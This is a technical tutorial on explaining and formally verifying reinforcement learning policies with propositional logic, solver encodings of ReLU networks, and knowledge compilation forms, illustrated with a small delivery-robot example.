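# Explaining and verifying reinforcement learning policies with logic

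## Policies as logical functions: the background and a running example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state the agent can be in. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, control traffic lights, schedule bridge repairs and choose drug doses for patients with sepsis. In most of this work, a neural network computes the action. Even if the network chooses well, nobody can tell from its weights why it chose an action, or be sure what it will do in an untested state.

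A policy is a function from states to actions. When a set of yes-or-no facts describes the state, propositional logic can express this function as a formula. A solver, which is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist, can then answer two kinds of question about the policy exactly. The first is which facts about the current state were enough to guarantee the action, whatever the values of the remaining facts. The second is whether the policy can reach a bad state when acting in its environment, and how likely that is. Practitioners usually approach these questions with heat maps that highlight the influential parts of an input, and with test runs. Heat maps suggest reasons but don't guarantee them, and test runs only sample the policy's behaviour, so they prove nothing about other runs.

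### The policy and its environment

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. For every state s and action a, a transition function gives a probability distribution over next states, written Tr(s, a, s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Some policies choose randomly among actions, but the policies considered here are deterministic and have no memory, so a policy π gives exactly one action π(s) in each state s.

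Fixing a policy π removes every choice from the MDP and leaves the induced Markov chain, which has the same states and the transition probabilities Tr(s, π(s), s′). As Gross (2026) explains in *COOL-MC*, a study of bridge maintenance, this chain contains all of the policy's observable behaviour, including the states it visits, the transitions it takes and their probabilities. Questions about the policy's behaviour are therefore questions about the chain, and they are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express properties such as "the probability of reaching failure within 10 steps is below 1%".

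A small delivery robot illustrates these definitions. Three Boolean variables describe its state: b is true when the battery is low, p when the robot carries a parcel, and d when it is at the dock. These give eight states, and there is a ninth, "stranded", which the robot can never leave. The robot has two actions. "Charge" brings the robot to the dock and fills its battery, setting d to 1 and b to 0, and leaves p unchanged. "Drive" sets d to 0 and flips p, since each trip either collects a parcel or delivers one. Driving with a full battery makes the battery low with probability 1/2. Driving with a low battery strands the robot with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves the battery low.

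Suppose that training has produced this policy: if carrying, charge when at the dock; otherwise charge when the battery is low. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the robot charges exactly when

(b ∧ ¬p) ∨ (p ∧ d)

is true, and drives in every other state. The table lists all eight cases. A string such as 110 gives the values of b, p and d in that order, and the last column is the induced Markov chain.

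| b | p | d | Situation | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | full battery, no parcel, away | drive | 010 or 110, each 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | full battery, no parcel, at dock | drive | 010 or 110, each 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | full battery, parcel, away | drive | 000 or 100, each 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | full battery, parcel, at dock | charge | 011 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | low battery, no parcel, away | charge | 001 |
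| 1 | 0 | 1 | low battery, no parcel, at dock | charge | 001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | low battery, parcel, away | drive | stranded 1/4, 100 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | low battery, parcel, at dock | charge | 011 |

The example needs no reward function, because the policy is already fixed, and its reasons and behaviour depend only on the formula and the transitions. Two rows look suspicious. In 110 the robot drives on a low battery and risks getting stranded, although it could have charged without risk. In 011 it charges a full battery and returns to 011. Whether either choice does any harm depends on whether the robot ever reaches that state from its starting state, which we can determine from the chain but not from the action column alone.

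### Prime implicants

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as b or ¬p. A term is a conjunction of literals, such as b∧¬p. A term is an implicant of "charge" if the policy charges in every state where the term is true. An implicant is prime if dropping any one of its literals leaves a term that is no longer an implicant.

For the robot, a few lines are enough to find them all. The policy charges in four states: 011, 100, 101 and 111. Written out in full, each of these is already an implicant with three literals; 011, for instance, is ¬b∧p∧d. When two of the four states differ in a single variable, they merge into a shorter implicant, because the robot charges whichever value that variable takes:

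- 100 and 101 differ only in d, which leaves b∧¬p.
- 011 and 111 differ only in b, which leaves p∧d.
- 101 and 111 differ only in p, which leaves b∧d.

No other pair of the four charging states differs in just one variable, so there are no other two-literal implicants. Every charging state appears in at least one merger, so no three-literal term is prime. A single literal is true in four states, so to imply "charge" it would have to be true in exactly the four charging states. But 011 and 100 differ in every variable, so no literal is true in both. The prime implicants of "charge" are therefore b∧¬p, p∧d and b∧d.

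The same procedure works for "drive", with the states 000, 001, 010 and 110. Merging 000 with 001 gives ¬b∧¬p, merging 010 with 110 gives p∧¬d, and merging 000 with 010 gives ¬b∧¬d. Again no single literal is enough, since 001 and 110 differ in every variable.

The term b∧d is not in the policy's formula, and adding it would be redundant because the other two terms already cover all four charging states. It is still a valid reason for charging, because a robot at the dock with a low battery charges whether or not it has a parcel. Someone who read only the formula could easily miss this.

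A prime implicant is a property of the whole function, and it explains a particular decision only in states where it is true. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) makes this distinction explicit and reserves the name "abductive explanation" for a prime implicant that is true of the given instance. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) calls the same thing a "PI-explanation". In its example of an admissions classifier, a poor entrance exam and poor grades together suffice for rejection, whatever else is in the application. Other papers use "sufficient reason". *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) arrives at the idea through abduction, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation. In *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), Marques-Silva says that the prime implicant and abductive approaches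 are equivalent, but prefers the abductive one because it extends to models with non-Boolean inputs and numerical outputs.

A set X of variables explains the action in a state v if every state x that agrees with v on X has π(x) = π(v), and no proper subset of X has this property. A contrastive example is a set Y of variables such that some state agrees with v everywhere outside Y but gets a different action. Again, the minimal sets are the interesting ones. In state 111, the robot has a low battery, has a parcel and is at the dock. It charges, and this action has two prime implicant explanations, p∧d and b∧d. Neither is more correct than the other, so a decision may not have a single reason. Changing d alone turns the action into "drive", and so does changing b and p together, so the minimal contrastive examples are {d} and {b, p}.

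### What heat maps, scores and test runs leave open

The most common explanation for agents that take images as input is a saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels with the most influence on the network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other researchers had supported with such maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

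Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the game Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. According to a well-known account, the agent learns to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and the saliency map does highlight the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern, the tunnel moved to the other side, but the map no longer highlighted it. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Tampering with that display hurt the agent's play by different amounts, yet the highlight stayed nearly the same; the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274. These experiments show that saliency maps can mislead, but they cover only two games and one training algorithm and do not establish how often this happens. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still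 describes saliency maps for such agents as primarily an exploratory tool, and counts only two earlier studies that had moved towards analysing them quantitatively and systematically.

Numerical scores have a different weakness, which is that they can give zero to a feature that alone determines the output. The most popular scoring tool, SHAP, is based on Shapley values from game theory. It measures how much the expected output changes when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two binary inputs. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, the first determines the output and the second makes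 no difference, yet their SHAP scores are 0 and 0.25 respectively. The first input scores 0 because learning it before the second raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while learning it afterwards lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, and these changes cancel.

The robot shows a milder form of this problem. If "charge" counts as 1, "drive" counts as 0 and all eight states are equally likely, the SHAP scores for state 111 are 3/8 for d, 1/8 for b and 0 for p. Yet b and p play the same role in the explanations, since either one forces the action together with d. The scores correctly measure average effects, but they can mislead when read as reasons for the action. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's ranking of features with the ranking from a logic-based replacement, scoring agreement from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and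 roughly zero on images of handwritten digits.

Test runs record a policy's real behaviour but can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs on average, the probability of not seeing it in 1,000 independent runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that empirical validation cannot rule out such failures. They add that, unlike a classifier's outputs, a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so a policy that is robust at every step can still fail when small errors compound over a long run.

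Analyzing the induced chain gives a computed probability instead of an estimate. For a policy that maintains three bridges, Gross calculated a 3.5% probability of violating the safety requirement within 20 years, against a theoretical minimum of 0%. Simulation would have revealed a failure that common, but not that 0% was attainable. The model's deterioration rates are artificial, as Gross warns, so the 3.5% applies only to the model. Likewise, any logical guarantee covers only the policy and environment as specified.

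A policy can also achieve good outcomes for bad reasons. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a treatment policy that achieved the highest survival probability possible in the paper's model. The policy relied mostly on the doses already given and much less on the patient's condition, so it might fail on patients unlike those in the data. Standard evaluation would have missed this. Gross found it by removing and shuffling input features, without deriving any prime implicants, so the case supports examining reasons as well as outcomes but does not show that doing so requires logic.

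### Circuits, quantifiers and the cost of an answer

With three variables, a person can check every state. With 30 there are over a billion states, and with 300 there are more states than atoms in the observable universe, so any method has to work on a compact description of the policy instead of the full table. The most general compact description is a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that computes an output from the input variables. For each input length, a circuit of polynomial size can perform any computation that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length. This includes running a neural network of moderate size with finite-precision weights. Circuits can also describe the environment. In a succinct MDP, the states are the assignments to n Boolean variables and circuits specify the transitions and rewards, so a short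 description describes 2ⁿ states.

There are two ways to answer questions about a policy from such a description. Encoding rewrites the policy as constraints, usually with extra variables, that a solver can query. Compiling rewrites it into a logical form in which chosen questions can be answered in time polynomial in the size of that form, though the form itself may be enormous.

Many questions about policies mix "for all" with "there exists". A quantified Boolean formula, or QBF, is a propositional formula in which these quantifiers, written ∀ and ∃, bind the variables. Let charge(b, p, d) stand for the robot's formula. Then

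∃b ∃d ∀p charge(b, p, d)

means that for some battery level and position the robot charges with or without a parcel. This is true for b = d = 1, which is the prime implicant b∧d in another guise.

The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose we also require that exactly one of b and d be true. Then ∀p ∃b ∃d (b ≠ d ∧ charge(b, p, d)) is true, because we can choose b = 1 and d = 0 when p = 0, and b = 0 and d = 1 when p = 1. If ∀p is moved to the end, the formula becomes false, because each of these choices works for only one value of p. The choices that make the original formula true follow the rule b = ¬p and d = p, which consists of two Skolem functions. A Skolem function gives the value of an existential variable from the universal variables that come before it, and a set of them covering every existential variable is a strategy for making the formula true.

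How hard such questions are depends on their form. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the resources needed to answer them grow with the size of the input. Six of these classes recur in work on policies.

| Class | What it contains | Example for a policy given as a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Questions where a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time | Is there a state in which the policy charges? |
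| coNP | Questions where a "no" has such a certificate | Does this term force "charge" wherever it is true? |
| Polynomial hierarchy | Questions with a fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all"; NP and coNP are its first level | Do some k facts about this state force the action? |
| PP | Questions about whether more than half of all candidates pass a polynomial-time check | Does the policy charge in more than half of its states? |
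| PSPACE | Questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Is this QBF, built from the policy, true? |
| P/poly | Questions that circuits of polynomial size can answer, one circuit for each input length | Does the policy charge in this state? |

P/poly places no limit on how hard the circuit is to find, so it is the natural class for asking whether a small policy exists, as opposed to whether anyone can compute it.

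Small changes to a question can put it in a harder complexity class. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* notes that, for an arbitrary formula and a given assignment that satisfies it, finding one prime implicant takes a number of calls to an NP solver that grows only linearly, while finding the shortest is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. According to Marzari and colleagues, checking whether a neural network policy takes an unsafe action anywhere in a given region of inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, and exactly enumerating all the unsafe inputs is harder still. These results concern the worst case, and they imply real difficulty only if the classes differ. Marques-Silva objects to treating them as predictions of difficulty in practice. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time in the worst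 case but almost never in practice, and solvers for logical constraints have improved enormously over two decades.

### Logic within explainable reinforcement learning

Explainable reinforcement learning tries to make agents' behaviour understandable to people, and a small part of the field uses logic. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from up to 2024 and sorts the methods by what they explain. It counts 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. Work on whole policies often trains a readable policy from the start, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. The alternative is to fit a surrogate, a simpler policy that imitates the trained one but may disagree with it in some states.

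Explanations of single actions are closest to prime implicants. Saulières counts 54 works that explain an action by the importance of features in the state. Of these, 32 use saliency maps, 15 use SHAP or the related tool LIME, and five generate counterfactual states. The other two fit none of these groups, and the survey has no group for logic-based explanations. Saulières lists model checking, the automatic verification of properties such as those written in PCTL, as a related domain that deserves more attention. Only 55 of the 238 papers in the survey tested their explanations on users. Proving that an explanation is correct does not replace such tests, because a correct explanation can still be useless to its reader.

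According to Marques-Silva, logic-based explainability dates from 2018 and 2019. It was developed for classifiers, but it applies directly to a single decision of a deterministic policy, because such a policy is a classifier whose classes are actions. Verification of trained policies has its own literature, and Marzari and colleagues report that the most mature tools there also examine one decision at a time and leave out the environment.

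That is a serious omission for an agent that acts repeatedly. Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that methods built for single decisions may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with what follows. They are discussing feature attribution, but the same objection applies to prime implicants. When the robot stands at the dock with a full battery and a parcel, p∧d is a correct and complete reason for charging, but it does not show that charging leads straight back to the same state, so that the parcel never leaves the dock.

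## Encoding a trained policy so that a solver can query it

The delivery robot's policy was already given as a formula. Training normally produces only a neural network, which someone has to rewrite as constraints before a solver can reason about it. For each state, the constraints should have exactly one solution, which pairs that state with the policy's action. To query a decision, one adds constraints and has the solver check whether any solution remains.

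A neural network consists of units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Most work on verification assumes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a sum z into max(0, z). Two such units are enough for the robot:

h₁ = max(0, 2b − 2p − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2p + 2d − 3)

The score for "charge" is h₁ + h₂, the score for "drive" is always 1/2, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. h₁ equals 1 when the battery is low and there is no parcel, and h₂ equals 1 when the robot has a parcel at the dock, so "charge" scores 1 in the four charging states and 0 in the others. The network therefore computes the same policy as the formula.

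### State variables

The robot's three variables are binary, and the encoding has to declare them so. A variable with more values needs more care. If the robot's position could be dock, depot or road, the usual treatment is one binary variable per value, plus the constraint

x_dock + x_depot + x_road = 1.

Without this "= 1" constraint, the solver could put the robot in two places at once. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux) uses "≤ 1" instead, which also allows a variable to have no value. A variable that must have a value needs "= 1".

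Selvey and colleagues encoded Action Schema Networks, a type of network for planning problems in which layers of modules for actions alternate with layers of modules for facts. Such a network also receives the goal as input, and for each action a flag showing whether the action is applicable, meaning that its preconditions hold. The solver must not set these flags freely, because they depend on the state. Let S_q be 1 when fact q is true, and E_a be 1 when action a is applicable. For an action with k preconditions, the constraints are

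E_a ≤ S_q for every precondition q

E_a ≥ 1 − k + (the sum of S_q over all k preconditions).

If any precondition is false, the first line forces E_a to 0. If all are true, the second forces it to 1.

### One ReLU unit

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values. The function max(0, z) isn't linear, so each unit gets an extra binary variable w, which is 1 when the unit passes z through and 0 when it outputs 0. Suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Then four inequalities make the output y equal to max(0, z):

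y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·w

y ≤ z − l·(1 − w)

With w = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give y = z. With w = 0, the first and third give y = 0.

For the robot's first unit, z = 2b − 2p − 1 ranges from −3 (when b = 0 and p = 1) to 1 (when b = 1 and p = 0). So l = −3 and u = 1, and the last two inequalities become y ≤ w and y ≤ z + 3(1 − w). With a low battery and a parcel, z = −1. Setting w = 1 would require 0 ≤ y ≤ −1, which is impossible, so w = 0 and y = 0. With a low battery and no parcel, z = 1, so y must be at least 1. This rules out w = 0, and the only solution is w = 1 and y = 1.

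The bounds usually come from propagating the extreme input values through the network layer by layer. Bounds that are too wide are still correct, but they slow the solver down. Solvers typically begin by letting w take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and wide bounds make this relaxation looser. When z = −1, it lets y rise to 1/2 with the exact bounds, but to 4.5 with bounds of −10 and 10. Bounds that are too narrow exclude some states from the encoding, so any later proof doesn't cover them. With l = −2, for example, a full battery and a parcel give z = −3, and neither value of w satisfies all four inequalities. A unit whose bounds are both positive or both negative needs no binary variable, because it never switches.

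Action Schema Networks use a smoother activation function than ReLU, equal to z for z ≥ 0 and eᶻ − 1 for z < 0. Selvey and colleagues write z = t − s, with t and s both non-negative, and use a binary variable w to force one of them to 0. The output is then t + e⁻ˢ − 1, whereas a ReLU would output t. Their solver, Gurobi, accepts the rules "if w = 1 then t ≤ 0" and "if w = 0 then s ≤ 0" directly, and approximates the exponential curve with short line segments.

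The main alternative is satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, which combines a solver for propositional logic with one for arithmetic. An SMT encoding can state a ReLU as two cases:

(z ≥ 0 ∧ y = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ y = 0)

Encoding each unit as a choice between two cases needs no bounds, and SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors. But as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, the logic solver may have to try every combination of cases, which means up to 2ⁿ arithmetic problems for n units.

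In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduced this work by postponing the choice between cases. Their algorithm lets z and y temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, repairs one violation at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs of that unit. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 prototype networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for drones, each with 300 ReLU units. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, Gurobi solved three, and Reluplex solved all eight. All eight queries had solutions, so this comparison did not test how well the tools prove that no solution exists.

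### The choice of action

The network outputs a score for every action, and the policy takes the applicable action with the highest score. For each action a, let OUT_a be its score and let the binary variable C_a be 1 when the policy chooses it. Selvey and colleagues add one variable, V, for the highest score among applicable actions, and four constraints:

- The sum of C_a over all actions is 1.
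- If C_a = 1, then E_a = 1.
- If E_a = 1, then V ≥ OUT_a.
- If C_a = 1, then V ≤ OUT_a.

Together, these constraints ensure that the chosen action is applicable and scores at least as high as any other applicable action, but they do not break ties. Suppose the robot's score for "drive" were 1 instead of 1/2, and the policy broke ties in favour of "charge". The policy would be unchanged, but the four constraints would allow either action in state 111. The solver could then pick "drive" and report that even the complete state does not force the robot to charge.

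Selvey and colleagues therefore put the actions in the order that the policy uses to break ties, and add a binary variable M_a that is 1 exactly when a is applicable and OUT_a = V. The tie-breaking rule is

if C_a = 1, then M_a − (the sum of M over all actions earlier than a) = 1.

This holds only if a has the top score and no earlier action shares it.

These constraints greatly increase the solver's running time, probably because they add a case distinction for every action. To set M_a to 0, the solver has to show either that a is inapplicable or that its score is strictly lower than V. This is harder in symmetric problems such as Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms. The policy often gives the same score to picking up different balls, so rough bounds on the scores cannot separate these actions.

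Selvey and colleagues avoid most of the computation by first running the solver without the tie-breaking constraints. Leaving constraints out can only add solutions, so if the solver finds none, the full problem has none either. If it finds a solution in which the chosen action is not tied with the one under test, that solution is also valid for the full problem. They add the constraints and run the solver again only when the two actions are tied.

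### The basic query

Every query uses the same encoding of the policy. To test whether some facts about a state force action a, one fixes those facts, leaves the other inputs free, adds the constraint C_a = 0, and asks the solver whether a solution exists. A solution is a state that shares the facts but gets a different action. If there is none, the facts force the action. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) write the same query as a condition on the inputs, a network and a condition on the outputs. They extend it to several steps by chaining copies of the network.

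In state 111 the robot charges. To test whether b and d are enough to force this, we fix b = 1 and d = 1, leave p free, and forbid "charge". "Drive" must then win, which requires h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1/2. The sums entering the two units are 1 − 2p and 2p − 1. If p = 0, then h₁ = 1, and if p = 1, then h₂ = 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so there is no solution and b∧d forces charging. If we fix only d = 1, the solver can choose b = 0 and p = 0. Both units then output 0 and the robot drives, so d alone is not enough.

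Safety questions about a single decision have the same form. The input condition describes a region of states, and the output condition describes a forbidden action. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the policy never takes that action in that region.

### A small encoding and a hard question

Each ReLU unit adds one binary variable, four inequalities and one equation with one term per incoming weight. The encoding therefore grows linearly with the number of weights. An ACAS Xu network needs at most 300 binary variables and 1,200 inequalities for its ReLU units. But 300 binary variables have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and every known method needs an exponential search in the worst case.

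Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, that is, both NP-hard and itself in NP. It is in NP because running the network is enough to check an input that satisfies the query. To prove that it is NP-hard, they translate a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", and the problem is whether some assignment makes the formula true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's literals, the expression

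1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. It takes one ReLU. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n exactly when the formula is true, so asking whether the network can output n is the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable.

This argument needs inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. When inputs can lie between 0 and 1, Katz and colleagues add an expression meant to exclude intermediate values. As printed, it fails to do so because it equals 0 at x = 1/2, which their condition allows. The theorem still holds, because requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 excludes every intermediate value. The left side equals x when x is at most 1/2 and 1 − x when x is larger, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

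Practical queries can be much easier. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLU units often produced bounds that fixed all the others. The annual competition for neural network verifiers even includes 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 formulas (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

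### Stochastic policies and continuous inputs

Many training methods produce a stochastic policy, which gives each action a probability and draws one at random. One option is to encode the policy that always takes the most probable action, as Selvey and colleagues do. The solver's results then hold only for that deterministic version. If the deployed policy still draws at random, it can take any action whose probability is above zero.

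For a truly stochastic policy, they note, an explanation would have to guarantee the whole probability distribution, which requires a more complex test. A weaker guarantee, such as a minimum probability for one action, can be much easier to check. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. With two actions, "charge has a probability of at least 60%" then means that charge's score exceeds the other by at least ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is a linear constraint on the scores. If the robot sampled its actions from these probabilities, b∧d would guarantee at least 60% for charge, because the difference in scores is always 1/2 when both are true. With three or more actions, a threshold on one probability involves a sum of exponentials, but comparing the probabilities of two actions still requires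 only a linear constraint.

Continuous inputs need little change to the encoding. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are a distance, two angles and two speeds, and each is declared with an interval of values instead of as a binary variable. A proof then covers every point in the intervals. The query does need to change, because fixing a distance to its exact measured value explains very little. Katz and colleagues let every input vary by up to δ and asked whether the advice could change. For one test point, they found that it could at δ = 0.05 and proved that it could not at δ = 0.025.

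### How encodings go wrong

If the constraints allow behavior that the real policy cannot produce, the solver may report a counterexample that could never occur, but its proofs still hold for the policy. The solver may "prove" something false if the constraints exclude behavior that the policy can produce.

Encodings often allow too much by including impossible states. Suppose the robot's encoding lets p be any number from 0 to 1. With b = d = 1 and p = 1/2, which would mean half a parcel, both units output 0 and the robot drives, so the solver reports that b∧d does not force charging. A person reading the solution would easily spot the error, but a program that computes explanations automatically would just add an unnecessary fact to the explanation. Selvey and colleagues likewise assume no background knowledge about which states are possible, and say that such knowledge can greatly simplify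 explanations.

Rounding can cause errors in both directions, because solvers for mixed-integer programs accept values that are almost whole numbers. If a solver accepts w = 0.00001 as 0 and a unit has a needlessly large upper bound of u = 1,000,000, the inequality y ≤ u·w lets the unit output up to 10 when it should output 0. Selvey and colleagues tightened the tolerance for such near-whole values to 10⁻⁹. They also excluded ten problems, eight from Blocksworld and two from Parking, because the solver's answers violated some constraint by more than 0.5. That threshold is loose, since a smaller violation could still reverse a close choice between two actions.

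The best way to check a counterexample is to run the real network on it. This also reveals ties, since the two top scores are equal. Ladner and colleagues describe how the 2026 competition made this check stricter. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property.

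Running the network cannot expose a false proof, because a proof doesn't supply an input to run it on. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their tool, which uses rounded arithmetic for speed, does not guarantee correct answers. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the last-placed tool gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

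A proof can also be correct but apply to the wrong version of a policy. The designers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then trained networks to replace it in under 3 megabytes. Reluplex found an input for which a network's advice contradicted the table, so a proof about the table would not have carried over to the network. Likewise, a proof about a decision tree or set of rules fitted to a network does not automatically carry over to that network. Smaller substitutions matter too. The image-recognition transformers in the competition have few layers, and their designers replaced one type of layer to make verification easier. Comparing outputs on many inputs can reveal a mismatch, but ruling one out requires encoding both versions and having the solver search for an input on which they differ.

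### What verifiers can handle

The VNN-COMP competition gives the best picture of the current scale of neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Like the other leading tools, it calculates bounds on the network's outputs, and when these are too loose to answer the query, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

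| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small image transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100%; next best 62% |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
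| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

Verification tools have made great progress on ACAS Xu. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved one property for 41 of the 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours per network, and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three tools solved every ACAS Xu query, including the four that timed out in 2017, within a limit of 116 seconds per query, though on different hardware.

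The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. The transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet only one tool solved all of their queries. That result is hard to assess because the designers had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples, so few of the remaining queries could expose a false proof. The image benchmarks also cover only small changes to a given picture. Explaining a policy usually means letting some inputs take any possible value. This is closer to cersyve, where the queries cover the entire state space and the networks have at most a few thousand parameters. Selvey and colleagues could encode and query planning policies trained to have few active modules, but the standard versions were too large for the solver.

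## Choosing a logical form: which questions it answers quickly and how large it gets

An encoding is small, but each question about it requires a new search. Compiling does most of the computation once, in advance. This helps with answering thousands of questions about one policy, or with counting the states in which it charges, which is hard for a solver that looks for one solution at a time. But the compiled form may be exponentially larger than the network.

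### Five forms of one policy

A formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, joins terms with "or". The robot's formula for charging, (b∧¬p) ∨ (p∧d), is a DNF with two terms. A formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, joins clauses with "and", where a clause joins literals with "or". Negating the two terms that cover the driving states, ¬b∧¬p and p∧¬d, gives a CNF for charging:

(b ∨ p) ∧ (¬p ∨ d)

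The list of all prime implicants is a DNF too, but a longer one, because it must include b∧d.

An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, is a flowchart that ends in "charge" or "drive". Each decision node tests one variable, every path tests the variables in the same order, and paths share any identical parts. The robot's diagram can test p first, then d if the robot has a parcel or b if it doesn't, which takes three decision nodes. Starting with b or d takes four or five. Bryant proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that each function has exactly one diagram once the order is fixed and redundant nodes are removed.

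The fifth form is deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF. It is a circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which only variables can be negated. "Decomposable" means that the inputs of an "and" gate share no variables. "Deterministic" means that no state makes two inputs of the same "or" gate true. The robot's two-term formula is already in this form, since one term requires ¬p and the other requires p. Adding b∧d would break determinism, because b∧¬p and b∧d are both true in state 101. Every OBDD is also a d-DNNF, because a node that tests v stands for (v ∧ one branch) ∨ (¬v ∧ the other branch).

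A policy with more than two actions needs one formula per action, and exactly one of them must be true in each state.

### Which questions are easy

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen such forms by their size and by which questions each makes easy. The table applies part of this map to a policy, with each form representing the "charge" function. "Yes" means that an algorithm can answer the question in time polynomial in the size of the form. "No" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

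| Form | Can the policy charge, given these facts? | Do these facts force it to charge? | Do two policies agree in every state? | In how many states does it charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted circuit | no | no | no | no |
| CNF | no | yes | no | no |
| DNF | yes | no | no | no |
| List of all prime implicants | yes | yes | yes | no |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | randomized test only | yes |
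| OBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The robot example shows where these differences come from. To test whether b∧d forces charging, it is enough to check that every clause of the CNF contains b or d. Here b∨p contains b and ¬p∨d contains d, so both are true whatever p is. With the two-term DNF, setting b and d to 1 leaves ¬p ∨ p. This is clearly always true, but deciding whether a DNF is always true is coNP-complete in general. The full list of prime implicants makes the test easy, because a term forces the action exactly when it contains one of the terms on the list.

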